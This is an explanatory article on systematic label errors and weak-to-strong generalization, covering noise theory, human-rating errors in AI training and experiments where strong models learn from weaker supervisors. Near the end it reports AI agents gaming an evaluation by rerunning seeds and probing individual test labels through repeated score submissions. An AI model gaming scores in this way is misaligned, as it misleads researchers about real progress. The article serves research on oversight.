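# Whether systematic errors in ground-truth training data limit an AI's ability to find those errors

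## What are systematic label errors, and why are they harder to find than random ones?

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from examples that already have answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show, X-rays labeled with a diagnosis, or pairs of chatbot replies with the better one marked. Practitioners call these answers ground truth, or reference labels. A reference label is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test the model, while the true label is the answer that is actually correct. The two sometimes differ because the people and instruments that produce reference labels make mistakes. Training fits the model to wrong labels in the same way as to right ones.

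A label audit is a search for wrong reference labels. Large datasets have too many labels for people to recheck by hand, so auditors use models, often the same model that was trained on the labels or another trained on labels from the same source. Whether this can work depends largely on the kind of errors in the labels. This matters in medicine and in the testing of AI systems, and it is more worrying in AI safety, because developers train language models on human ratings of their answers. If the raters make consistent errors, a model may learn those errors as part of the task and then be bad at finding them.

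An auditor can use a model to look for label errors in three ways. The simplest, audit by disagreement, is to compare the model's predictions with the reference labels and flag every example where they differ. The auditor can also ask the model for criticism by showing it a case with the recorded answer and having it argue that the answer is wrong. The third way is to look inside the network for latent knowledge, which is information the model represents but does not necessarily state. This is typically done with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each method works only if the model has acquired some information that contradicts the label being checked.

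### Random, class-conditional and systematic error

A random label error can't be predicted from the example. For instance, a radiologist might misclick and record a healthy wrist as broken, then correctly label the next healthy wrist, which looks the same. A systematic error follows a pattern in the examples, so a model can learn to predict it.

One common source of such patterns is the labelling rule. If a hospital tells its readers to record only fractures that need treatment, readers who follow the instructions will label every hairline crack "no fracture". Another source is the instrument. An old scanner may blur fine lines so badly that no one could see a crack in its images. Errors also gather in particular groups of cases, as when readers who trained on adults mistake the growth plates in children's bones for breaks. Labellers may also lack skill. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026)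 observe in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that annotators without enough training are systematically more prone to misclassify in fields such as medical imaging.

Many people can share those limits. A comment under Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, describes a hypothetical case in which all the raters believe some popular falsehood. The language model may have trained on papers by specialists who know better, but the raters reward the false answer, so the model learns to give it. In a more extreme version, the specialists believe the falsehood too.

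Chew and colleagues approach all this with the tools of survey research and psychometrics, where statisticians have long treated a recorded answer as a true value plus an error. Put together, their equations give the label that annotator *i* assigns to item *j* on occasion *t* as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is a stable tendency of the annotator, and σ_ijt is the effect of passing circumstances such as fatigue. Fact-checking provides an example of each kind of error. For β_j, the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is false, but annotators label it "unverifiable" because it is ambiguous. For ρ_i, one annotator labels a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures "true" on two occasions, while another labels it "false" both times, because they differ in medical expertise. For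 σ_ijt, the same annotator labels the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is "true" on one occasion and "false" on another.

Repeated labelling exposes some of these errors. Lapses show up as inconsistency when the same annotator labels a case twice, and personal tendencies show up as disagreement when several annotators label it. But a difficulty that misleads every annotator produces the same wrong answer each time, which looks like consensus. Whether a personal tendency reaches the model as a pattern depends on who labels which cases. If cases are randomly divided among fifty annotators, one person's tendency becomes something close to random error, but if that person labels all the X-rays from the night clinic, a model can learn the tendency.

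Most technical work on noisy labels assumes simpler errors, either random or class-conditional. Under class-conditional noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. Fractures might be mislabeled more often than healthy bones, but an obvious fracture is as likely to be mislabeled as a faint one. Chew and colleagues attribute the popularity of these assumptions to how poorly researchers understand the mechanisms that produce real annotation errors.

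All of these definitions require that a true label exists. That is doubtful for hate speech or sentiment, and Chew and colleagues allow the true label to vary from one annotator to the next. The requirement is easier to meet for bone fractures, which are either present or absent.

### A thousand X-rays

Suppose that 100 labels are wrong in a set of 1,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a fracture. The errors might be spread at random over the whole set, affecting a tenth of the fractures and a tenth of the healthy bones. They might instead fall at random on fractures only, so that each fracture has a one-in-four chance of being labeled "no fracture". This is called class-conditional noise. Or the errors might be the set's 100 faint fractures, all labeled "no fracture".

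The best possible predictor of the labels gives each image the label that images of its kind most often have. When errors are scattered at random over the whole set, nine in ten images of any kind are labeled correctly, so this predictor always gives the true answer. It disagrees with the reference labels on exactly the 100 wrong ones, and audit by disagreement finds them all. The same happens when the errors fall at random among the fractures, because three in four fractures are still labeled correctly. But when the errors are in the faint fractures, every faint fracture is labeled "no fracture", so the best predictor also answers "no fracture". It then agrees with every reference label, and the audit finds none of the errors.

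| | Errors at random over the whole set | Errors by lot among fractures | Errors on all faint fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor's answer on the 100 images | true label | true label | wrong label |
| Wrong labels flagged | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Score on a test set with labels of the same kind | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Score against the true labels | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Suppose 10% of the labels in a set of X-rays are wrong, and a developer has only those labels to test a model against. If the errors are random, a flawless model will appear to fail 10% of the time. If they are systematic, such as faint fractures labeled as normal, a model that has learned the same errors will look perfect. A radiologist who caught every faint fracture would score 90% on that second test set and look worse than the model.

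More data does not help. Ten thousand X-rays from the same hospital would contain about a thousand faint fractures, all marked "no fracture", and a model trained on them would learn the hospital's error more precisely. A bigger or more flexible model does not help either. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) dispute the common view that a sufficiently flexible learner, such as a deep network, makes it safe to ignore uncertainty about the choice of model, arguing that this view assumes the data include every relevant feature and measure it without error.

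The model's expressed uncertainty would not reveal these errors. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to randomness in the system itself, as the variance of the outcome given the input. Applied to labels, this means that if one in ten is wrong at random, each label has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a good model will express a little uncertainty everywhere. The faint fractures are always labeled "no fracture", so their labels have a variance of zero, and a model that has learned them well will predict "no fracture" there as confidently as it does on a healthy wrist.

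Real blind spots are usually partial. Suppose the readers miss 40 of the 100 faint fractures, and nothing in the images shows which 40. "Fracture" is still the more common label for such images, so the best predictor answers "fracture" for all 100, and the audit finds all 40 errors. Now suppose they miss 60. The best predictor answers "no fracture" for all 100, so the audit flags the 40 correct labels and none of the 60 wrong ones. If an auditor changed the flagged labels, all 100 fractures would be labeled "no fracture". A model that outputs probabilities will put about 60% on "no fracture", so an auditor can still see that labels for this kind of image conflict, but not which ones are right.

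This tipping point can be calculated exactly when errors are spread evenly over all the wrong classes, which is called symmetric noise. With K classes and an error rate η, the true label has a share of 1 − η and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The true label remains the most common as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), or η < (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, at any error rate below the threshold, statistically consistent networks trained with no correction for the noise approach the best achievable classifier as the data grow. The theorem covers the X-rays with scattered errors but not the faint fractures, because the error rate on that kind of image is 100%.

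The best predictor is an idealisation, and real networks differ from it in two ways. They can memorise their training data, noise included, as Priebe and colleagues acknowledge, and a network that has memorised a random error reproduces it. (Confident learning, a widely used auditing method, avoids this by using predictions from models that were not trained on the example being checked.) Real networks can also fail to learn a pattern in the labels. If faint fractures are rare and look much like plain ones, the model may apply what it learned from the plain ones and predict "fracture" despite the labels. This failure would make it worse at predicting the labels but better at finding errors in them.

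### Why labels alone cannot settle the matter

The trouble with the faint fractures has a general form. Write y for the label on an image, f for the truth and e for the error, so that y = f + e. Pick any other function h of the image. Then

y = f + e = (f + h) + (e − h)

and the labels fit equally well with a world in which the truth is f + h and the error is e − h.

In the example, with "fracture" coded as 1 and "no fracture" as 0, e is −1 on the faint fractures and 0 everywhere else. Setting h equal to e gives a world in which the faint lines are harmless marks on the bone and every label is correct. Setting h to 1 on every ankle that is really healthy, and 0 elsewhere, gives a world in which those ankles are broken too, and the readers missed those breaks as well as the faint fractures. Both worlds produce the same labels as the real one, whether there are a thousand or a million, so no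 procedure that works from the X-rays and labels alone can tell the three worlds apart.

Random errors can be separated from the truth only with an assumption. If the errors average out to zero on every kind of image, then the average label is the truth, and h must be zero, because otherwise e − h would not average out to zero. For yes-or-no labels, the corresponding assumption is that the true answer is the more common label on every kind of image. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the labels. An auditor who treats scattered disagreements as mistakes is assuming, usually with good reason, that the image determines whether the bone is broken and that slips of the finger don't depend on the image.

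Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about people. They ask how to infer what someone wants from what she does when she doesn't always act sensibly. They divide behaviour into a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π, the rule that gives her action in each situation, is then p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can be defined to output π regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation adds nothing, just as more X-rays add nothing about the blind spot.

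One might hope to break the tie with Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and they find that it favours the wrong candidates. Three degenerate explanations come out about as short as any explanation can be:

- the person wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way;
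- she is perfectly rational, and each thing she does is exactly what she wants;
- she is perfectly irrational, and wants the opposite of each thing she does.

The explanation that most people would accept, in which the person has recognisable desires and biases, is longer than these. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives another explanation, about as long as the acceptable one, in which the person's values are the exact opposite of their real ones.

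Interpreting a person as perfectly rational corresponds to setting h equal to e, which treats the labels as the truth. That requires no separate account of mistakes, so a preference for simplicity favours concluding that there were none. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this preference could be countered by a "normative assumption", a premise about human wants or human reasoning that observing behaviour cannot supply. People often agree when they judge someone irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share such premises.

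Their argument about simplicity is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to restrict themselves to "reasonable" ones. The identification argument for labels is rigorous, but it only rules out recovering the truth from labels alone, and most auditors have other information. A model may have learned about bones from textbooks, or from another hospital's X-rays. Someone may have sent fifty of the patients for a CT scan and so obtained trusted labels that do not share the suspected error. Either kind of outside information can favour f over f + h, so a systematic error that is undetectable from the labels alone may still be easy to find with the right comparison.

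### The dispute over massive label noise

The experiments in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) have become a point of contention about how much of this matters for real networks. The researchers trained ordinary image classifiers on data in which wrong labels vastly outnumbered right ones. They started with a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added some number of randomly labelled examples for each one, and then measured the classifiers' accuracy on a clean test set.

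On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. One in ten random labels is right by chance, so 11 of every 101 labels were correct. That is an error rate of 89%, compared with 90% if every label were random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, a harder photographic dataset, a network reached 70% with five random labels per clean one, counting an answer as right if the true label was among its five best guesses. Cruder models did worse, with a simple perceptron falling to 40% on MNIST at the highest noise level. The networks also needed more clean examples as the noise rose. Reaching 90% on MNIST took 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels per clean one, and 10,000 with fifty.

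Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by how errors average out. Each training step follows the average push from a batch of examples. Random labels push in every direction and roughly cancel, while the correct labels, which are slightly more common than any single wrong label, add up. With an infinitely large batch, uniform noise weakens the push toward the right answer without changing its direction. Systematic errors would not cancel, because they all push the same way on the same kind of image.

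Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that favour one class. With 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST, uniform noise leaves the correct digit with about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit with about 9.5%. They gradually raised the share of one wrong digit until it tied with the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the uniform-noise result until the two were nearly tied. Favouring digits in random order did slightly more harm than favouring those that networks easily confuse with the correct one. They conclude that networks can withstand wrong labels that favour one class, as long as the correct label remains at least slightly more common than any other.

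In Davis's dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimist Simplicia applies this to AI safety. She asks why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance if a network can perform well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the right answer is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The pessimist is interrupted before he can present his evidence.

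A reply in the discussion underneath takes the standard answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who holds that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human ratings therefore predicts the errors too, and a system that has learned the ratings perfectly has learned something other than what people want. He adds that a system that perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the people who gave them. Apart from that last claim, the argument is the same as in the faint fractures example, with ratings in place of diagnoses.

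The commenters disagreed about whether the label-noise experiments count against Yudkowsky. One took them as a sign that the problem he raised is not obviously catastrophic, since performance held up even when wrong labels were biased toward easily confused classes. Another noted that the correct label was never less common than a wrong one. This commenter read the plotted curve as showing that accuracy drops from nearly 90% to about 50% when the two are equally common, and said the network would learn the wrong digit if the wrong label were more common. Rolnick and colleagues exclude the tie from their general finding and give no accuracy for it in their text, but 50% is roughly what guessing between two equally common labels would give. They did not test anything past that point.

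The more optimistic commenter had a good reply. Labellers who often call a 1 a 7, but less than half the time, are making a regular error that can be described briefly. If networks learned such errors, accuracy should fall as the error became more frequent, and it hardly does. The counter-argument is that networks do learn the error, but the way researchers score classifiers hides it. A network trained on 1s of which a fifth are labelled 7 should learn to give 7 a probability of about 20%. Its top answer is still 1, and accuracy counts only the top answer, so accuracy doesn't fall until the two labels are equally common. Someone objected that accuracy should then stay flat up to that point, whereas in the experiments it falls as uniform noise increases. A shortage of data probably explains the fall, given how steeply the need for clean examples rose with the noise.

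The top-answer account seems right, and it means that the experiments provide little evidence about systematic error either way, as the commenter who defended Yudkowsky conceded. Rolnick and colleagues let a wrong label depend on the class of the digit but never on the individual image, so a faintly drawn 1 was as likely to be mislabeled as a bold one. In the X-ray example, this corresponds to mislabeling one fracture in four at random, which is well within the margin they found to be safe. The blind spot for faint fractures also mislabels one in four, but it affects all hundred faint fractures and none of the other three hundred, and the class average hides this. The error rate has to stay within the safe margin for each kind of image that the network can tell apart. Rolnick and colleagues don't claim otherwise; they model bad labels as the product of a random process, and they warn that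 developers still need test sets vetted by experts.

For human ratings, we would therefore need to know which kinds of wrong answers most raters prefer to the right ones, and whether a network can recognize those kinds. Experiments in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one come closer to testing this, because a weak model's mistakes depend on the example.

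## Does a strong model copy the mistakes of a weaker supervisor?

When a small language model labels data, it may misread long sentences or lack facts that a larger model has learned, so it makes the same mistakes on similar examples. A larger model trained on these labels could learn the mistakes as part of the task. It could also become more accurate than the labels if its earlier training already covered the task and the labels only had to show which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The larger models nearly always became more accurate than the smaller models that supervised them, but they also copied some of the smaller models' mistakes. How much they copied seems to depend largely on how predictable the mistakes are.

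The researchers wanted to study a problem that does not fully exist yet, in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

### Three training runs and a score

Each experiment consists of three training runs. In the first, the researchers finetune a small pretrained model (train it further on a specific task) using examples with reference labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels a fresh set of examples. In the second run, they finetune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. In the third, they finetune the original large model on the reference labels, which gives a ceiling for what it can do with good supervision. Most of the models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

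The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with reference labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A newer vision model reached 74.9% when trained on reference labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, a PGR of about 0.42.

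On a yes-or-no task, the student's gain is the number of supervisor errors it avoids minus the number of correct labels it gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor labels 70 of 100 test examples correctly. The student disagrees with it on 20, correcting 16 wrong labels and getting 4 correct ones wrong, so the student scores 82. If the ceiling is 90, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. An auditor who compared the student's answers with the supervisor's labels would flag those 20 examples and find 16 of the 30 wrong labels. PGR gives some indication of how useful the student would be for a label audit, but it measures only the net gain. A PGR of 0 could mean that the student copied every label, or that its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

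The experiments also use the datasets' reference labels as ground truth, and in the ChatGPT data those labels are human raters' choices. PGR can therefore show whether a student avoids the errors of a small model, but not whether it avoids the errors of the people who made the dataset.

### How much the students recovered

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions converted from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such a model's scores to train the chatbot, but the researchers did not take that step.

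The language datasets gave the best results. When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at about the level of the much weaker GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap (a PGR of about 50%). PGR was above 20% even at the largest differences in size between supervisor and student, and it rose as either one grew. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some strong chess students did worse after training on a very weak supervisor's moves than they did without finetuning. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

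Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, so the last result matters most for AI safety. The researchers concluded that plain training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to models more capable than the raters. They left open the question of why the results differed between the language datasets and the reward data.

Two changes to the training method helped on some tasks. In chess, the researchers trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labeled its data, which improved the results of the largest students. The same method gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using the raters' preferences, and this raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

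### Signs of copying

With unlimited data and a student flexible enough to fit any pattern, plain training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. The students did better partly because training stopped early. On the reward data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its test accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. Every training example was still new at that point, so the student wasn't memorising individual wrong labels. It probably learned the task first and then the pattern in the supervisor's errors.

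Burns and colleagues measured the harm from training too long on weak labels by stopping when accuracy on the true test labels peaked. Someone with only weak labels could not do this. Stopping there raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points on reward modelling, and by 15 points on the language tasks compared with the end of training. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only part of that benefit.

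The second sign of copying is how often students agreed with their supervisors. After plain training, the rate of agreement was consistently high, and in many cases it was noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement can exceed accuracy only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 examples and the student agrees with it on 80, at most 70 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so at least 10 are shared errors. The researchers found this pattern on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

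Surprisingly, however, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors and received the same training. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a strong model to check a weak model's labels, but it may not apply to errors from other sources, because the errors of small language models may be unusually hard for a large one to reproduce.

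Even when a student model copied its supervisor's errors, its internal activations still contained information about the correct answers. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used the reference labels to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A probe on the original base model reached 72% accuracy. A probe on the model finetuned on weak labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers, while finetuning the whole model on reference labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations. However, training the probe required reference labels, which someone who suspects all the available labels does not have.

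### A loss that favours the student's own answers

If a strong student already has a good sense of the task, training could let it stand by its own answers when they conflict with the labels. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on example x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from a target. The new second target, f̂_t(x), is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much this second target counts.

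The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α is 0.75. Under plain training the target is 0.3, which pulls the student toward "no". Under the confidence loss the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which reinforces the student's "yes".

The researchers raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others over the first fifth of training, so early on the students learned mostly from the weak labels. They also reset the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half came out as "yes". This relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common, and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

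The loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. In a few of the best cases, the student matched the true labels more closely than the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, training with the loss worked slightly worse than plain training.

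The same mechanism could also reinforce errors, because the loss strengthens whichever answer the student already favors, regardless of why the student favors it. If the student has learned the supervisor's error by the time α rises, its rounded answer repeats the error and the blended target reinforces it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses a related need to ask whether the strong model has the correct answer at all before trying to improve weak supervision.

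Adding random noise to the weak labels made students imitate those labels less, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to stop a network from fitting its data too closely, did not help significantly either.

### Same accuracy, different errors

In the main experiments, the errors are the ones small language models happen to make. The paper's most direct evidence on systematic error is in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues constructed the errors themselves and kept the accuracy of the labels fixed.

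They began with a case in which the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. They ran a set of science questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations for each question as a long list of numbers, or features. The weak supervisors were linear probes that could use only the first few features. The strong student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could always copy a supervisor by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

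The student performed barely better than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor's labels far more often than those labels were correct, so it had learned the errors as well. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because of limited data and a mild penalty on large weights. The student had the information it needed for better answers, and a probe trained on reference labels used that information, but training on the weak labels did not reward the student for doing so. It could best predict the labels by copying the supervisor's mistakes, as with the faint fractures that every reader marks "no fracture".

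The researchers then replaced these labels with reference labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the earlier supervisors' accuracy. The student became substantially more accurate than its new labels. The features and the error rate were the same as before, and the only difference was whether the features could predict the errors.

A third version combined both kinds of error. The researchers added varying amounts of random noise to the labels from a probe that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature probe, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

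This last result makes PGR harder to interpret. Suppose a supervisor's systematic errors leave it 75% accurate, and flipping a fifth of its labels at random lowers their accuracy to 65%. A student that removes only the random noise returns to 75%. If the ceiling is 85%, its PGR is 10/20, or 0.5, though it hasn't corrected a single systematic error. Small language models probably make some random mistakes as well as systematic ones, so part of the PGR in the main experiments may come from removing the random ones, and the published scores don't separate this from the correction of systematic errors.

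#### Errors tied to length or to confidence

The next test used full finetuning on the language datasets. For each dataset, the researchers took the weak supervisor's error rate and created other label sets with exactly as many errors, in different places. They flipped the labels of:

- examples chosen at random;
- the longest examples, or in another version the shortest;
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident;
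- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confident and correct.

Flipping labels by length creates a simple systematic error. If a supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, the longest 30% of examples all have the wrong label, and a student can fit every label by learning the task and reversing its answer on long texts. Such a student has a PGR of zero. The confidence-based flips depend on what the strong model finds hard or easy. In the first version, the wrong labels fall on examples where the ceiling model hardly preferred one answer to the other. In the second, the wrong labels all contradict answers that model would have given with great confidence.

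Generalization varied greatly between these label sets, though all were equally accurate. With the real weak supervisor's labels, the student often improved at first and then learned the supervisor's errors. When the errors depended on length, the student learned them much faster. When labels were flipped at random, it often kept improving throughout training and never learned the errors. The confidence loss reduced the late copying of the real supervisor's errors.

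An auditor cannot tell from the accuracy of the labels how many of the wrong ones a model would flag. Randomly flipped labels are also the least useful stand-in for human error, and the researchers warn that it is easy to construct error types that generalize well but are very unlike the errors people make when supervising a more capable system.

#### When the answer is in the prompt

The final test made copying as easy as possible. The researchers ended every prompt with a sentence that gave the weak supervisor's label and asked the student for its own, so the student only had to repeat that label to copy the supervisor.

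Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

| | Original tasks | Weak label written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PGR, plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| PGR, confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit was small compared with its margin of error. Pretraining had not changed, so the large models presumably contained as much relevant knowledge as before. But training didn't push them to use it, because repeating the verdict fitted the labels perfectly.

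This is an extreme case. Real data rarely contain the label in plain words, but they may contain something close to it. If raters reliably prefer longer or more flattering replies, a model can learn to predict the rating from length and flattery, which are visible in every reply, without judging whether the reply is correct.

### From small models to people

Burns and colleagues say that one of the main ways their set-up could mislead is that future models may find their supervisors' errors easier to imitate. Their students had never been trained to predict what small models say, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current models do. Trained on human labels, such a model might give the answers a human would give, as a "human simulator" does in theoretical work on alignment. Larger students copied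 a small model's errors less, but that trend could reverse with human labels because a larger model may be better at predicting human errors. Its situation would then be closer to the test in which the prompt included the label.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raises a second concern about pretraining. Many of its language tasks resemble online material such as science questions and answers, so the students may have seen people perform the task well before any weak supervisor was involved. Future systems may have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these could be harder to draw out with weak labels. The AlexNet experiment addresses part of this concern, because the vision models had never trained on any labels. PGR was 0.42 for one model and 0.58 for another, which suggests that the effect does not depend on having seen the answers.

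People predictably label hard cases less accurately than easy ones, so a developer might discard the hard cases and train only on those that people can label correctly. The researchers tested this approach using correct labels, so that only difficulty varied. Models trained on easy chess puzzles did well on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000, the level of a strong club player, they did no better than models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often performed well. Discarding the cases that people mislabel stops the model from learning those errors, but whether it then gets those cases right depends on what it learned elsewhere.

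The researchers proposed checking the analogy directly, for instance by having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for the strongest available models, but left that to later work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges a related gap in its experiments, which did not test whether a supervisor that is deliberately misaligned, rather than merely limited, might pass its behaviour to the student.

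### Newer models and biased supervisors

The difficulty remains with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment at Anthropic with two small open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. It argues that brief training on weak labels does not in general recover the correct function, because both the labels and the student's starting point are biased.

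Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. After five days, and after spending about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the same chat data. Several of their methods compared the weak labels with signals from the strong model. One method, which reached 0.93, used a probe to find a candidate "truth" direction in the strong model's activations and gave little weight to examples where this conflicted with the weak label. Another, which reached 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and combined this with the strong model's initial preference to produce corrected labels.

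The 0.97 may be inflated. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this in ways no one had anticipated. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, they ran the code. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. These tricks raise PGR without using either the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge. However, the researchers had chosen the chat data because it was harder to exploit, and the best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets, so the gain is probably partly real.

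A second method transferred to mathematics but failed on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much weaker on code. The label-correcting method had a similar problem at a larger scale. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, since they tried only a forced choice between two letters. Either way, the method needs usable judgments from the strong model that are independent of the labels, and it lacked them on realistic preference data.

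These experiments still use a small model's natural errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, instead studied supervisors with a known systematic bias. In Waterbirds, one of their four image datasets, 95% of the original training images show a bird against a matching background. A supervisor trained on such images can learn to classify the bird by its background. They examined what happens when a stronger vision model trains on this supervisor's labels.

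Averaged across model pairs, the student still improved on its supervisor on all four datasets when its training images had the same imbalance as the supervisor's. The gain shrank as the researchers added more images that broke the pattern, up to an even balance, even though balanced data usually help a model ignore the background. A plausible reason is that the supervisor makes most of its mistakes on these images, so adding more of them gives the student more wrong labels of the same kind. When the supervisor had learned from balanced images and had no such bias, adding more of these images did help.

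Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to retrain the student on only the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the labels less than usual. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose by 21% in relative terms. Where the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, the confident examples tended to include fewer mismatched images, so part of the benefit seems to come from dropping images that the supervisor mislabels. Dropping them improves the student, but an auditor would want to examine those images. The experiments cover only vision models, with all but the final layer frozen.

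Other methods try to identify trustworthy labels by comparing several supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns during training how much weight to give each supervisor, and it usually gives the most to the best one without any information about their accuracy. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) work on models that score individual steps of biological reasoning. They warn that plain training on automated labels teaches such a model its supervisors' systematic errors. Their method rates each label by how much the supervisors agree on that step, measured as one minus the variance of their votes, and by how much they agree on the 20 most similar steps.

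Both ratings depend on the supervisors making different mistakes. A mistake they all share looks like consensus, as it does among human annotators, and gets the highest possible rating. The supervisors probably misjudge the similar steps in the same way, so those steps get high ratings too. Chan and colleagues have some protection against this, because some of their labels come from continuing the reasoning and checking whether it reaches a known final answer. That check uses information that doesn't come from the supervisors, though a faulty step can still lead to a correct answer.

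*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically that, for a broad class of simple students, a supervisor's usefulness depends on which of its errors the student can represent. Even a perfect measure of each supervisor's accuracy would therefore not be enough to decide which one to use.

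## What decides which errors a model inherits?

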